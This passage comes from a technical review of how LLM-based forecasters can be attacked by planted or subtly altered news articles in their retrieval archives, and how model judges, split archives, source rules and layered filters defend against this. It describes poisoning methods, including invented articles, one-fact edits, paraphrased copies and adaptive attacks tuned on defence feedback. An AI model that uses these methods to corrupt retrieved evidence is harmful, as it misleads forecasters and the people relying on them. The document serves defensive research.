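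Matching articles by event alone would also group genuine coverage, because real newspapers write about a real investigation from all these angles. Checking where each article says it got its information could help separate independent reports from derived ones, but an attacker can invent a different witness for each article. More modestly, the deployer could rerun the forecast without the whole group. If the result changes sharply, the deployer knows which event to verify.

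### Requiring independent sources

Many newsrooms want two independent sources before they publish a claim. A forecaster could apply the same rule by ignoring any event that only one group of articles reports. Metales and colleagues tested this in their experiment with real articles. They accepted a claim once two groups had reported it, without using a model to judge it. The rule admitted 1% of the false claims spread by copies, 10% of those spread by reworded copies and 45% of those spread by copies with invented details. It admitted 99% when two separately written articles made the same false claim, so an attacker who knows the rule needs only two articles that don't resemble each other.

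Even a second report from a reputable outlet may not be independent. Hanley and colleagues studied stories that unreliable sites covered more than anyone else. They estimate that when reliable sites picked up such a story from elsewhere, it came from an unreliable site 44% of the time. The estimate relies on a loose definition of copying, but it suggests that a planted story could reach a trusted newspaper and then seem to have two sources.

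The rule also rejects every true exclusive until another outlet confirms it. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, the rule accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth of them had only one source, but 22% when four fifths did. Exclusives can be especially valuable to a forecaster because they may contain news that other forecasters have not yet considered.

A milder version would limit how far a single-source report can move the forecast until another outlet adds its own evidence. This would cap the damage from one planted article, but it would also slow the forecaster's reaction to a genuine scoop. The limit would have to depend on how often single-source reports turn out to be true, which the deployer could estimate from past news in the same field.

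## Language models as judges, and filters used together

A model judge is a language model that reads a single retrieved passage and decides whether it is fabricated, without waiting for a second source. Judges catch almost every wholly invented article, but they also reject a large share of genuine news and usually miss genuine articles in which an attacker has changed one fact. Other filters can catch some of the articles that judges miss, as long as the filters don't all miss the same ones.

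### How the judge works

Software companies already offer tools that screen retrieved text before a model uses it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, for example, look for hidden instructions, sensitive data and irrelevant passages. Zhang and Stadie used the same approach to look for false news:

1. The forecaster retrieves five passages.
2. The forecasting model reads each passage alone, in a separate call. The prompt gives the date of the forecast and asks whether the passage is fabricated, meaning that it is not a genuine published article.
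3. The program drops every passage that the model calls fabricated.
4. The same model forecasts from the remaining passages. In 5% of cases none remain, and it forecasts from the question alone.

The judge removed 99.7% of the invented articles. The reversal rate fell from 74% to 23% on 100 stock questions with the planted article at the top of the five passages, and from 67% to 17% on stock questions from ForecastBench. Between 17% and 20% of opposing stock forecasts reverse even without a planted article, so the judge eliminated nearly all of the attack's effect. It also eliminated the 25-percentage-point loss of accuracy on the ForecastBench questions when the planted article pointed the wrong way.

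These results depend on what the models are prompted to check. One forecaster has a built-in grader that marks each passage as correct, ambiguous or incorrect and drops the incorrect ones. A planted article still reversed 84% of this forecaster's opposing forecasts, about as many as for forecasters without a grader. The models apparently check for fabrication only when prompted to, and then they report far more of it than there is.

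### Why it rejects genuine news

The judge also removed 34% of the genuine passages. It removed 47% of the genuine articles that Zhang and Stadie gave the forecaster and that the forecaster had not already found. In a separate test, they showed four models each passage from 195 sets of five, with one planted passage and four genuine ones in every set.

| Model | Planted articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
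|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |

The main reason is that all of this news is more recent than the models' training data. The judge has no search tool, so it can't check whether a company received a fine last week, and it has trouble telling a surprising true story from an invented one. The choice of model still makes a large difference. GLM-5.3 Flash wrongly flagged far fewer genuine passages than the others, but it missed about one planted article in twelve.

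A flag from this judge is weak evidence. The judge flags 99.7% of planted articles but also 34% of genuine passages, so a flag only triples the odds that a passage is fabricated. Suppose one search in a hundred returns a planted article. If those hundred searches return 500 passages, the judge would flag the planted one and about 170 genuine ones. Almost all the flags would be false, so a deployer could not use them as an alarm.

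The models did much better when the prompt said that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, picking the right one in 94% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. They can evidently rank passages by how suspicious they look, even though their threshold for calling a passage fabricated is wrong. However, the fabricated passage came first in these sets. If the models saw the passages in that order, a bias toward the first passage may account for part of the result.

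A real forecaster never gets this hint, but a deployer could still use the ranking. The deployer could always drop the most suspicious of the five passages. Without an attack, this would discard 20% of the genuine passages instead of 34%, but if an attacker had placed two articles, at least one would get through. Alternatively, the judge could give a score instead of a yes or no, with the cut-off set on a sample of genuine news, as with a perplexity filter. Zhang and Stadie tested neither option, so it is unknown how many planted articles a judge would catch while wrongly flagging only 5% of genuine ones.

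### Warnings that don't change the forecast

If a deployer keeps the flagged passages and passes the judge's doubts on to the forecasting model, the model may not act on those doubts. In another of Zhang and Stadie's experiments, forecasters read two planted articles that pointed in opposite directions. They mentioned the conflict in their written reasoning in 83% of cases, but did not hedge on the direction in any of the 614 forecasts.

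Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, found a similar gap in conversations about health, finance and software security. Models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters read conflicting documents and then recommended an action. People rated a sample of 200 conversations, and the share of dangerous recommendations differed by only about two percentage points between conversations where the model had acknowledged the conflict and those where it hadn't. The models were small, and the sample had only 50 conversations for each. But together with the forecasting result, this finding suggests that a warning should come with a rule, such as a limit on how far a flagged passage can move the forecast.

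Dropping passages changes forecasts even on days without an attack. Zhang and Stadie classified each stock forecast as up, down or "no call", with "no call" meaning that the predicted move was too small to act on. With no planted article, the judge changed 27% of these decisions, while rerunning the forecaster changed 18%. Many of the changed forecasts became more cautious. Of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on, only 37% stayed large enough and kept their direction. Accuracy did not fall measurably, but the test was too small to detect a loss of a few percentage points.

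### One changed fact

For 46 questions, Zhang and Stadie had a model change one fact in a genuine article so that it supported the attacker's side. The judge removed 35% of these altered articles and 34% of genuine passages, so it could not distinguish the two. Nearly everything in an altered article is real, including the writing, and the judge cannot look up the changed fact.

The altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts both with and without the judge. Removing a third of these articles should have lowered the rate by about five percentage points, but 46 questions are too few to show such a small change.

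The judge still gives some protection, because it forces the attacker to use a weaker article. Without a judge, an invented article reversed 74% of opposing forecasts. A changed figure is less dramatic than an invented bankruptcy, and since 17% to 20% of forecasts reverse anyway, the altered articles may have caused reversals in only 12% to 15% of cases. The forecaster's own search did find altered articles more often than invented ones, in 26% of runs compared with 17%, but this difference could be due to chance.

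A judge with its own search tool might do better, especially against altered articles, because it could find the original and compare the two. If the event was invented, the judge could only find that nobody else had reported it, which is also true of a genuine scoop. Zhang and Stadie did not test such a judge. It could also help against other attacks that start from real text, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, which rewrites a legitimate source document.

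### The judge with a split archive

Zhang and Stadie combined the judge with a split archive. Each of eight runs searches a different eighth of the passages, and the system reports the median of their forecasts. A single planted article can reach only one run, so it can't move the median far.

The two defences have different weaknesses. Four articles that present one invented event from different angles can reach several runs, but the judge flags nearly all of them as invented. The judge often passes a single altered article, which reaches only one run. To beat both defences, an attacker needs many copies of an altered article. In the table, these copies are the altered article and a model's paraphrases of it, which keep the changed fact.

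| Articles in the archive | Reversal rate, split archive only | Reversal rate, split archive and judge | Runs where an article got past the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 4 invented, different angles | 38% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 1 altered | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| 4 altered copies | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| 8 altered copies | 18% | 14% | 23% |
| 16 altered copies | 26% | 18% | 38% |

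Rerunning the undefended eight-run system without any planted articles reversed 9% of forecasts, so four articles of either kind had no visible effect on the combined defence. Sixteen altered copies raised the reversal rate to 18%, which was 11 percentage points above the rate for four copies (95% interval 2 to 20). This met the criterion Zhang and Stadie had set beforehand for counting the defence as beaten, which was a rise of at least ten points that chance could not explain.

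That is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only 42 questions, the 18% is not statistically distinguishable from the 9% without an attack. The share of decisions that changed, 17% against 9%, suggests somewhat more clearly that the copies had an effect. But the attacker did not keep revising the copies until they passed the judge, and the tests stopped at sixteen copies, so a more determined attacker might do better.

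The combined defence needs 48 model calls per forecast, 40 to judge the passages and eight to forecast. The cost is a minor concern. A forecast from a single search cost about $0.003, so even if every call cost that much, the total would be about $0.14, compared with $0.26 for one run of the rebuilt AIA Forecaster.

Its effect on ordinary forecasts is a bigger drawback. With no attack, 29% of decisions differed from those of the undefended eight-run system, compared with 9% when Zhang and Stadie simply reran that system. Splitting the archive caused most of the difference, changing 25% of decisions without the judge. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%, and the judge discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read.

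Only a deployer who owns the index can split it. The AIA and Grok designs, which found the planted article most often, rely on indexes their deployers don't own, so they could use the judge but not the split archive.

### When layers multiply

Suppose two filters each catch 90% of planted articles and wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones, and their mistakes are independent. The results depend on how the deployer combines the filters.

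| Rule | Planted articles removed | Genuine articles removed |
|---|---|---|
| One filter only | 90% | 10% |
| Remove if either filter flags the article | 99% | 19% |
| Remove only if both filters flag it | 81% | 1% |

If a flag from either filter is enough to remove an article, a planted article has to get past both. When each filter misses 10% of planted articles and their errors are independent, the chance of that is 10% × 10%, or 1%. However, this rule removes nearly twice as many genuine articles as one filter alone. Requiring two flags keeps most of the genuine articles, but an attacker then has to fool only one filter. If both filters react to the same feature of the text, they make the same mistakes, and the second adds little under either rule.

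*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) gives an example of layers whose effects do multiply. It describes an attack on question answering in which a program edits a genuine passage so that the search engine will still rank it highly after a change, and a language model then adds a sentence with a false answer. One such passage per question made Llama 2 endorse the false answer 57.5% of the time.

Qian then added defences at two stages. In the first, the search matched both keywords and meaning, and a second model, called a reranker, reordered the results by reading each passage together with the question. This lowered the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 41.5%. In the second, tested separately, the model answered from each of five passages alone and the majority answer was used, which lowered the rate to 38.2%. If the two defences worked independently, using both should lower the rate to 27.6%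 (57.5% × 0.72 × 0.66, using unrounded values). The measured rate was 25.6%, at six times the usual running time. Using ten passages lowered it to 21.3%, at eleven times the usual running time.

The search part of this defence could backfire in forecasting. Qian's attack tunes the passage to one kind of search engine, so a different search disrupts it. But a planted news article is relevant to the question without any tuning. Zhang and Stadie compared five search methods. The one that combined keyword search, search by meaning and a reranker retrieved the planted article in 15% of runs, while the other four did so in 2% to 4%. The combined method picked out the article because nothing else in the archive matched the question so precisely.

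### A rule that requires two flags

Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, chose the cautious rule for the first stage of their defence, to avoid throwing away useful documents:

1. One filter groups the documents by meaning and flags those that sit unusually close to the centre of a group, because attackers often write several similar texts for one question.
2. Another filter has a language model list the people, things and relations in each document. It flags the document if they look too different from those in ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand.
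3. The program removes only the documents that both filters flag.
4. A language model then checks each document retrieved from the rest against the question, the other documents and its own knowledge, and answers only from those it trusts.

In the heaviest attack on HotpotQA, the false answer appeared in an undefended Mistral model's output 98% of the time. Steps 1 to 3 alone reduced this rate to 56%, step 4 alone to 25%, and the full system to 8%. The combined rate would have been about 14% if the two stages (steps 1 to 3 and step 4) had worked independently, so they complemented each other well.

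Much of this protection would probably be lost in forecasting. Step 4 provided most of it, and the model could often draw on what it had learned in training because the questions had settled answers. That training would not cover last week's news. A forecaster would also need hand-checked documents for each new subject. And because the first stage requires two flags, a lone planted article could pass simply because it did not belong to a tight group, however suspicious its content looked. Si and colleagues tested their system against established attacks but not against an adaptive attacker.

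Yu and colleagues also compared several filters, but the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether layered filters work. A source filter, a multi-layer filter and a filter given the correct list of false documents all left the share of dangerous answers within about five percentage points of the share with no filter. The false documents had hardly increased that share, so there was little for any filter to prevent. The model that answered had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the model that rated the answers agreed with human raters only slightly more often than expected by chance. The comparison also included no adaptive attacker.

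### Defences that faced an adaptive attacker

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, tested a layered defence against an attacker who knew how all of it worked. It combines duplicate removal with a search for suspicious groups:

1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates, keeping the higher-ranked copy.
2. It groups the remaining passages by meaning. The cut-off for how close two groups must be to merge adapts to each question.
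3. It gives every group of three or more passages a score:

   suspicion = relevance to the question × log(number of passages + 1) / average distance from the group's centre

4. It removes the group with the highest score. If no group has at least three passages, it keeps everything.

The formula looks for a large, tight group of passages that closely matches the question, because several passages written to support the same false answer tend to form such a group. With five planted passages per question on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 77% of the time against an undefended Llama 2 model and 6% of the time against GuardRAG.

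Jiao and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker wrote the five passages as two groups, of three and two. The attack still succeeded only 6% of the time, but this test was probably easier than they intended. GuardRAG removes at most one group, so if the passages had formed two groups, it could have caught no more than about 60% of them. It caught 99%, so the passages nearly always ended up in one group.

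In the stronger attack, the attacker generated 15 passages and used feedback from the defence to choose the five that were hardest to group. This raised the success rate to 23%, and 64% of answers were correct, compared with 88% in the easier test. The attacker in the forecasting experiments gets no feedback, so 23% may overstate how often it would succeed with five articles. But that attacker may need only one article, and GuardRAG cannot remove a planted article if there are no similar articles to group it with.

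GuardRAG also wrongly discards genuine passages that paraphrase one another. When Jiao and colleagues filled the search results with such passages, GuardRAG discarded 36% of the genuine material, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. News coverage of a major event is similar, since many outlets reword the same agency report.

Qian also tested an adaptive attacker, but only against the search layers. The attacker used the same reranker as the defender to guide the edits, which raised the attack's success rate from 41.5% to 44.1% and the time per passage from 15 to 51 minutes. The attacker never faced the majority vote, so the 25.6% for the full defence applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about it.

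### One change that defeats several filters

A perplexity filter, a machine-text detector and a model judge all examine the article's text. A genuine article with one detail altered keeps the rest of the original reporter's wording, so the filter and the detector should find little unusual in it, and the judge treats it like any other genuine passage. Running all three would discard more genuine news without adding much protection against this attack.

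Source checks can also all fail on the same document. A false press release on an established newswire, like the 2021 Litecoin release, could pass checks of the domain, its history and its reputation. If a person wrote the release, it could also pass a machine-text detector.

Even repeated use of one filter gives less protection than multiplying its failure rates would suggest. In the test with sixteen altered copies, at least one copy got past the judge in 38% of the runs. If the runs had failed independently, a copy would have got through in five or more of the eight runs for about 15% of the questions. Zhang and Stadie found that this happened for 38% of the questions, probably because paraphrases of the same article tend to pass or fail together.

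Filters are more likely to multiply protection when they examine different things. An attacker who alters a newspaper's article usually can't publish it on the newspaper's site, so a domain check may catch what the judge misses. Filters work even better together when getting past one makes it harder to get past another. An altered article passes the judge because it stays close to a genuine one, but a near-duplicate check is designed to detect that closeness. If the search returns both versions, a program can match them and flag the fact on which they differ. The attacker could avoid the match by having a model reword the whole article, but a machine-text detector might then flag it.

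The program should compare articles across the whole archive before splitting it up. If the deployer splits the archive into eight parts at random, the original and the altered version land in the same part only one time in eight. Otherwise, no single run includes both.

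## What filtering costs when few outlets cover a question

Filtering out a genuine article does little harm when ten outlets have reported the same court ruling, but on a question about a local election or a regional permit, that article may be the only report. The harm a filter does depends on how much search improves the forecast and on whether other articles can replace the ones it removes.

### What search adds to a forecast

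Search improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score by 0.031 on 76 prediction-market questions when the forecaster had no access to market prices. A filter that removed every article would lose this gain. Alur and colleagues found a much smaller gain in a separate comparison on ForecastBench, where agents that chose their own searches scored 0.114, against 0.123 without search. With the weaker of two search services and three queries written before the model saw any results, the score was 0.122, which left almost no gain for a filter to remove.

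Two newer benchmarks give further estimates. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents built on eight models with 287 questions, all dated 1 July 2026. The agents could search only material from before that day. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open, and later had models forecast from the saved results. In the table, the first benchmark's scores are converted from another scale.

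| Forecaster | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, market questions | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| AIA agents, separate ForecastBench comparison | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.009 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Wang and colleagues | 0.209 | 0.173 | 0.036 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Wang and colleagues | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.021 |
| Kimi K3, Wang and colleagues | 0.236 | 0.183 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Tao and colleagues | 0.260 | 0.217 | 0.043 |
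| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Tao and colleagues | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.082 |

Kimi K3 read many pages per question, while Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one on average. Across the eight models, those that read more gained more, so a filter can probably do more harm to forecasters that read many pages than to those that read few.

The gain also depends on what the forecaster does without evidence. Gemini's 0.300 is worse than the 0.250 from always answering 0.5. A deployer who switched to 0.5 whenever the filter left nothing would lose 0.032 instead of 0.082. Where a prediction market exists, its price is a better fallback. Copying the price would have scored 0.096 on the AIA Forecaster's 76 questions, only 0.011 worse than the system with search. But obscure questions often have no market, or one with very few trades.

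Search doesn't always help. On an earlier set of 232 questions, dated 1 March 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly worse with search than without it, and two smaller models gained at most 0.016. Those agents could make fewer searches, which may be part of the reason. In the July set, search moved forecasts on 41 questions from worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 to better, and on 11 questions from better to worse. In one case that Wang and colleagues traced, several models trusted a launch date relayed on social media over a newer official statement. Nobody had attacked these forecasters, so some of the articles a filter removes by mistake would have made forecasts worse.

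### News archives and the open web

An archive of established news is easier to defend than the open web because its owner controls what enters it. Wang and colleagues tested how much forecasters lose by relying on such an archive. Theirs held 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles. For the open web, they had a model check each page and withhold any with later information, which removed 16% of pages.

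GPT-6 Astra scored 0.180 with the archive alone, 0.174 with the web alone and 0.173 with both. The other models showed a similar pattern, and the researchers could not distinguish the combination from either source alone for any of them. So on average, each source could largely replace the other.

Technology, health and culture are exceptions to the average. In these fields, the average gain from search was between 1.7 and 3.5 points without the web and between 4.0 and 6.3 with it. Points are on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Questions in these fields often ask whether a model release, a drug approval or a film opening will go ahead as planned. The answer tends to be on the website of a company, a regulator or an industry body, which a news archive may not include. In finance and economics, where the press covers scheduled releases closely, the gain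 was about 2.7 to 4.5 points with or without the web.

An allowlist of only news outlets would have much the same gaps as the archive. A forecaster using one could lose around half the value of search in technology, health and culture, though these three fields had only 67 questions in total. Adding the regulators and companies named in each question to the list would be an easy remedy.

### How often there is enough evidence

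*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often a news archive can support a forecast. The paper builds a benchmark from Polymarket questions and 18.8 million news articles. For each candidate question, one model wrote 8 to 14 search queries, and another judged whether the 15 best results held enough evidence for an informed forecast. The second model also rejected questions whose results gave away the outcome.

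This check reduced 1,777 training questions to 1,338 and 378 test questions to 230. The archive therefore held enough evidence for at least 75% of the training questions and 61% of the test questions. The true shares are somewhat higher, because some questions were removed for leaked outcomes rather than too little evidence, and the published counts don't separate the two.

The shares would probably be much lower for obscure questions. Ye and colleagues had already dropped every question without steady trading, which cut the training candidates from 9,051 to 1,965 and the test candidates from 7,590 to 423. They also judged the evidence two days before each market closed, when most of the coverage had appeared, so a forecaster working a month earlier would have had less to read.

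In *Forecast-Dojo*, access to the archive and other research tools improved the scores of all 12 models tested. Scores improved about ten times as much from one forecast date to the next when a lot of new evidence had appeared as when very little had. A filter that removes a week's only new report may therefore remove most of what search could have added that week. But *Forecast-Dojo* can't show how much search helps on the thinly covered questions it left out.

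### What one search service misses

The choice of search service can matter more than the choice of model. Tao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the results from each of their four search services, and its Brier score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255, a spread of 0.043. The spread between the four models they ranked using the same results was 0.027. Most of the spread between services came from Serper, which returns Google's results. The other three services were within 0.006 of one another.

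About four fifths of the web addresses came from only one of the four services. When the forecasters did much worse than the market, an AI judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information they had missed as to information they had misread. Often another service had returned the missing fact, or nobody had searched for it.

A report can look uncorroborated because the search missed another report that supports it. Before treating a lone article as suspicious, a deployer should run the same query through another service. This takes little effort, and when few outlets cover a question, one extra article can double the evidence. The second search can also return another planted article, so the near-duplicate check has to cover both sets of results.

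Missing dates are another problem. Only 37% of the documents in *ForecastGym* had a date, so a publication-history filter that rejected undated pages would have removed nearly two thirds of the evidence before any other check.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented documents, and its outcomes are plausible guesses rather than measurements. The question is whether a district council will approve a permit for a wind farm at its June meeting. A search returns six documents:

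- **Agenda.** The council's website lists the application and says that the planning officer recommends approval.
- **Local weekly.** A reporter, using a language model to polish the text, quotes three councillors who intend to vote yes. No other outlet has this.
- **Residents' group.** A website registered two months ago to oppose the wind farm names two councillors who will vote no.
- **Agency story, two copies.** Two regional dailies carry the same background piece about the developer.
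- **Planted article.** A new site with a newspaper-like name reports that the developer has withdrawn its application. A language model wrote the article.

| Filter | Genuine documents probably removed | Planted article |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of large publishers | Agenda, weekly, residents' group | Removed |
| Reputation cut-off that excludes unrated sites | Agenda, weekly, residents' group | Removed |
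| Minimum domain age of 90 days | Residents' group | Removed |
| Cut-off for low perplexity | Agenda | Removed, unless the attacker varied the wording |
| Machine-text detector | Weekly | Removed, unless a person wrote it |
| Near-duplicate grouping | None, but the agency story counts once | Kept |
| Model judge | One or two of the five | Removed |
| Two independent sources for every claim | Nearly everything | Removed |

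The allowlist and the reputation cut-off leave only the agency story, which contains nothing about the vote. The weekly fails the reputation check only because it has no rating, and the detector removes it because of the polishing. The two-source rule is the strictest, because the two agency copies count as one source.

The age limit does best here, but only because the attacker used a new domain. If the attacker had bought an old one, the limit would have removed the residents' group and kept the planted article.

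If a deployer removed everything that any of these filters flagged, at most the agency story would remain. To keep the agenda, the deployer could admit the council's own domain by hand, which would get it past the first two filters, and exempt verified official pages from the perplexity filter. No simple exception would keep the weekly's report, which has the most information about how the vote will go.

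### Most flags are wrong

Suppose 1 article in 1,000 is planted, and a filter catches every planted article but also flags 5% of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 articles, it flags all 100 planted ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine ones, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of its flags would be wrong.

Wrongly rejecting genuine articles does more harm when few outlets cover a question. If a filter rejects 5% of genuine articles and its mistakes are independent, a forecaster with ten genuine articles per question would lose at least one on 40% of questions (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but would usually still have nine to read. With only one genuine article per question, the forecaster would have none left on 5% of questions.

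A less accurate filter makes the difference larger. The model judge removed 34% of genuine passages, so a question with one genuine report would lose it about a third of the time. With five reports, the judge would remove all of them in only 0.5% of cases if its mistakes were independent. They were not independent, and Zhang and Stadie's forecaster had no passages left in 5% of cases.

### When a filter pays for itself

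A simple calculation shows how common attacks must be before a filter improves the average score. It needs four numbers:

- q is the probability that someone has attacked the question.
- d is the probability that the filter removes all the planted text when there is an attack.
- c is the cost of the genuine evidence that the filter removes, in Brier points.
- D is the damage from a successful attack, also in Brier points.

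Without the filter, the expected loss is qD. With it, the forecaster loses c on every question without an attack. On an attacked question, it loses c if the filter works and D if it doesn't. The filter pays when

qD > (1 − q)c + q[dc + (1 − d)D]

which, as long as D is greater than c, simplifies to

q > c / (c + d(D − c))

The best available source for D is Lu and Zhang's more cautious forecaster, whose Brier score rose by 0.188 when five articles were planted per question. Using the AIA Forecaster's gain of 0.031 from search as c assumes that the filter is no better than switching search off. If the filter also catches every attack, it improves the average Brier score only when attackers target more than 0.031/0.188, or about 16%, of questions.

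| Assumptions | c | D | d | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.031 | 0.188 | 1 | 16% |
| Filter stops only half the attacks | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.5 | 28% |
| Search is worth less, as in the separate ForecastBench comparison | 0.009 | 0.188 | 1 | 5% |
| Forecaster falls back on the market price | 0.011 | 0.188 | 1 | 6% |
| Damage beyond that of five neutral articles | 0.031 | 0.145 | 1 | 21% |
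| Filter loses a tenth of the value of search | 0.0031 | 0.188 | 1 | 1.6% |

The last row matters most in practice. A filter that removes a few replaceable articles is worth using even when attacks are rare, but strict filtering is hard to justify if it eliminates the benefit of search.

These figures are rough. The values of c and D come from different systems and questions, and the forecaster used to measure D ran on a small model whose forecasts got worse even when it read neutral articles. The calculation also assumes that a filter which misses an attack does no other harm, and that every question matters equally. The average Brier score can fail to reveal an attack, such as one that pushes every forecast towards no when most questions resolve no. By this formula, no filter would be worth using against such an attack.

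Nobody has measured q. If 1 article in 1,000 were planted and attackers chose questions at random, about 1% of questions with ten articles would have a planted one. Real attackers choose questions with money or votes at stake, so most questions would have a q near zero and a few would have a q far above the break-even point. A deployer should therefore set the filter's strictness separately for each question.

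Thin coverage raises both c and D. In the wind farm example, suppose the right probability given all the genuine documents is 0.80, and the forecaster gives 0.50 when it has only the agency story and 0.15 after reading the planted article. If the right probability is π, forecasting p instead adds (p − π)² to the expected Brier score. The allowlist then adds (0.50 − 0.80)², or 0.09, about three times the c in the starting case. The attack adds (0.15 − 0.80)², or 0.42, more than twice the D in that case. The break-even point is 21%.

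If the deployer uses only the detector, which removes the weekly's report, the forecast might be 0.70. The loss from filtering is then 0.01, and the break-even point is about 2%. For this question, choosing a filter that leaves the agenda in place matters far more than any plausible error in the estimate of D.

### How a filter can concentrate planted text

A filter that removes a larger share of the genuine articles than of the planted ones leaves the forecaster worse off than before. If planted articles make up a share s of the documents, and the filter has a detection rate t and a false positive rate f, the planted share afterwards is

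s(1 − t) / [s(1 − t) + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

This is greater than s whenever f is greater than t.

Lu and Zhang's stricter relevance rule raised the planted share from 4.1 of 10 articles to 3.7 of 5. If both versions of the forecaster read as many articles as they were allowed, tightening the rule removed about 10% of the planted articles but 78% of the genuine ones. The forecast also moves more as the planted share grows. Five planted articles moved the standard forecaster by 0.39, nearly twice as far as usual, when they made up at least three quarters of what it read.

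Relevance rules are especially risky on niche questions because a planted article is entirely about the question, while genuine local coverage rarely addresses it directly. A council agenda may cover thirty items, and a profile of a candidate may mention the election in one line.

Search ranking can similarly concentrate text before any filter runs. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 general questions and added machine-written pages one at a time. When machine-written pages made up half the total, they took 68% of the top ten places in a keyword search and 76% when a language model ranked the results. These pages combined material from the genuine results. They reduced the variety of sources without spreading false claims, and the answers remained about as accurate as before.

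The results were better for pages with deliberately altered facts, which took about a fifth to a quarter of the places in the keyword search but almost none when the language model did the ranking. This is some evidence that a stricter model does not always rank planted text higher. However, Yu and colleagues used questions with established answers, so the ranking model may have recognised the errors, which it could not do with last week's council news. The altered pages were also written without the genuine results and may have been less relevant.

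A deployer can check whether filtering has left a forecast dependent on too few sources without knowing which articles are planted. The program should record how many documents and separate sources remain after each filter. If a filter reduces eight sources to one, the forecast depends on that source.

### Alternatives to deletion

Deleting a flagged article treats it as certainly false, which the base rates seldom justify. A flag from the model judge about triples the odds that a passage is fabricated. It raises a 1% chance to about 3%, so the passage is still 97% likely to be genuine. If the chance was already 20% because somebody has a strong motive to fabricate evidence, the same flag raises it to 42%.

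One alternative is to limit the weight of each article. Lu and Zhang had their standard forecaster make a separate forecast from each document, plus one from no document at all, and took the median of these forecasts. This improved the Brier score on clean news from 0.250 to 0.222, because the forecaster no longer raised its probability just because it had more to read. With one planted article per question, only 18% of eligible forecasts reversed, not far above the 12 to 13% that reversed when the forecaster was rerun. With five planted articles pushing towards yes, 52% reversed, because the planted articles often made up the majority.

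With few documents, taking the median can weaken or cancel the effect of genuine evidence. Suppose the only genuine article supports a forecast of 0.80, a planted one supports 0.15, and the forecast without documents is 0.50. The median is 0.50, so the planted article has cancelled the genuine one. A second planted article that also supports 0.15 lowers the median to 0.325. With no attack, the median of 0.80 and 0.50 is 0.65, so the forecast moves only half as far as the genuine article supports. Splitting the archive also weakens the effect of a lone genuine article, which reaches only one of the eight runs. Zhang and Stadie found that splitting cut the response to a fresh genuine article by about a third.

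Another option is to keep the article but widen the forecast, moving it part of the way back towards what it would be without the report. The program makes one forecast with the report and one without it, then averages them according to the chance g that the report is genuine:

final forecast = g × forecast with the report + (1 − g) × forecast without it

Suppose a local paper is the only outlet to report that a factory will close. The right probability of closure this year is 0.8 if the report is genuine and 0.3 if it is invented. The table shows how much the expected Brier score increases when the forecaster doesn't know whether the report is genuine.

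| Chance that the report is genuine | Believe it | Drop it | Average the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.013 | 0.238 | 0.012 |
| 80% | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

Averaging is never worse than believing or dropping the report, if g is right. When a report is 95% likely to be genuine, averaging is barely better than believing it, while dropping it makes the forecast much less accurate. Averaging helps most with doubtful reports. The deployer could estimate g from how often other outlets later confirmed similar lone reports, though such records are a poor guide to a question that somebody has a special reason to attack.

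The program has to do the averaging, because models don't reliably become more cautious when their evidence conflicts. When Zhang and Stadie planted two opposing articles, the median stock forecast was 1.9 times as large as without them, and the share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% to 31%.

The program should average the two forecasts last, after correcting each one for hedging. Alur and colleagues found that models generally hedge too much, giving 0.6 where 0.85 would be right, so the AIA Forecaster ends with a correction that pushes probabilities away from 0.5. If the program moved a forecast towards 0.5 before this correction, the correction would partly undo the change.

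Sending a question to a person makes sense when a short enquiry could settle it. For the wind farm, one call to the council would be enough to find out whether the developer had withdrawn. But a person can't check every flag. With a 5% false positive rate and ten articles per question, 40% of questions would have at least one false flag.

The deployer can use the same arithmetic to choose which questions to send. After averaging, the remaining expected loss is g(1 − g) × Δ², where g is the probability that the report is genuine and Δ is the difference between the forecasts with and without it. A report that is 80% likely to be genuine and moves the forecast by 0.5 leaves a loss of 0.04. A report that is 50% likely to be genuine but moves the forecast by only 0.1 leaves 0.0025. The phone call should therefore be about the first report, even though the second is more likely to be false. The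 deployer should also multiply the loss by what is at stake, since the Brier score is the same whether the question is casual or a large investment depends on it.

Zhang and Stadie found that on ForecastBench's stock questions, the planted article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next seven days but 54% for the next 30, so the attack was strongest when there was least time to check the story. If nobody can reach the council before the forecast is due, the program can issue the averaged forecast, name the report it depends on, and run again when the council answers.
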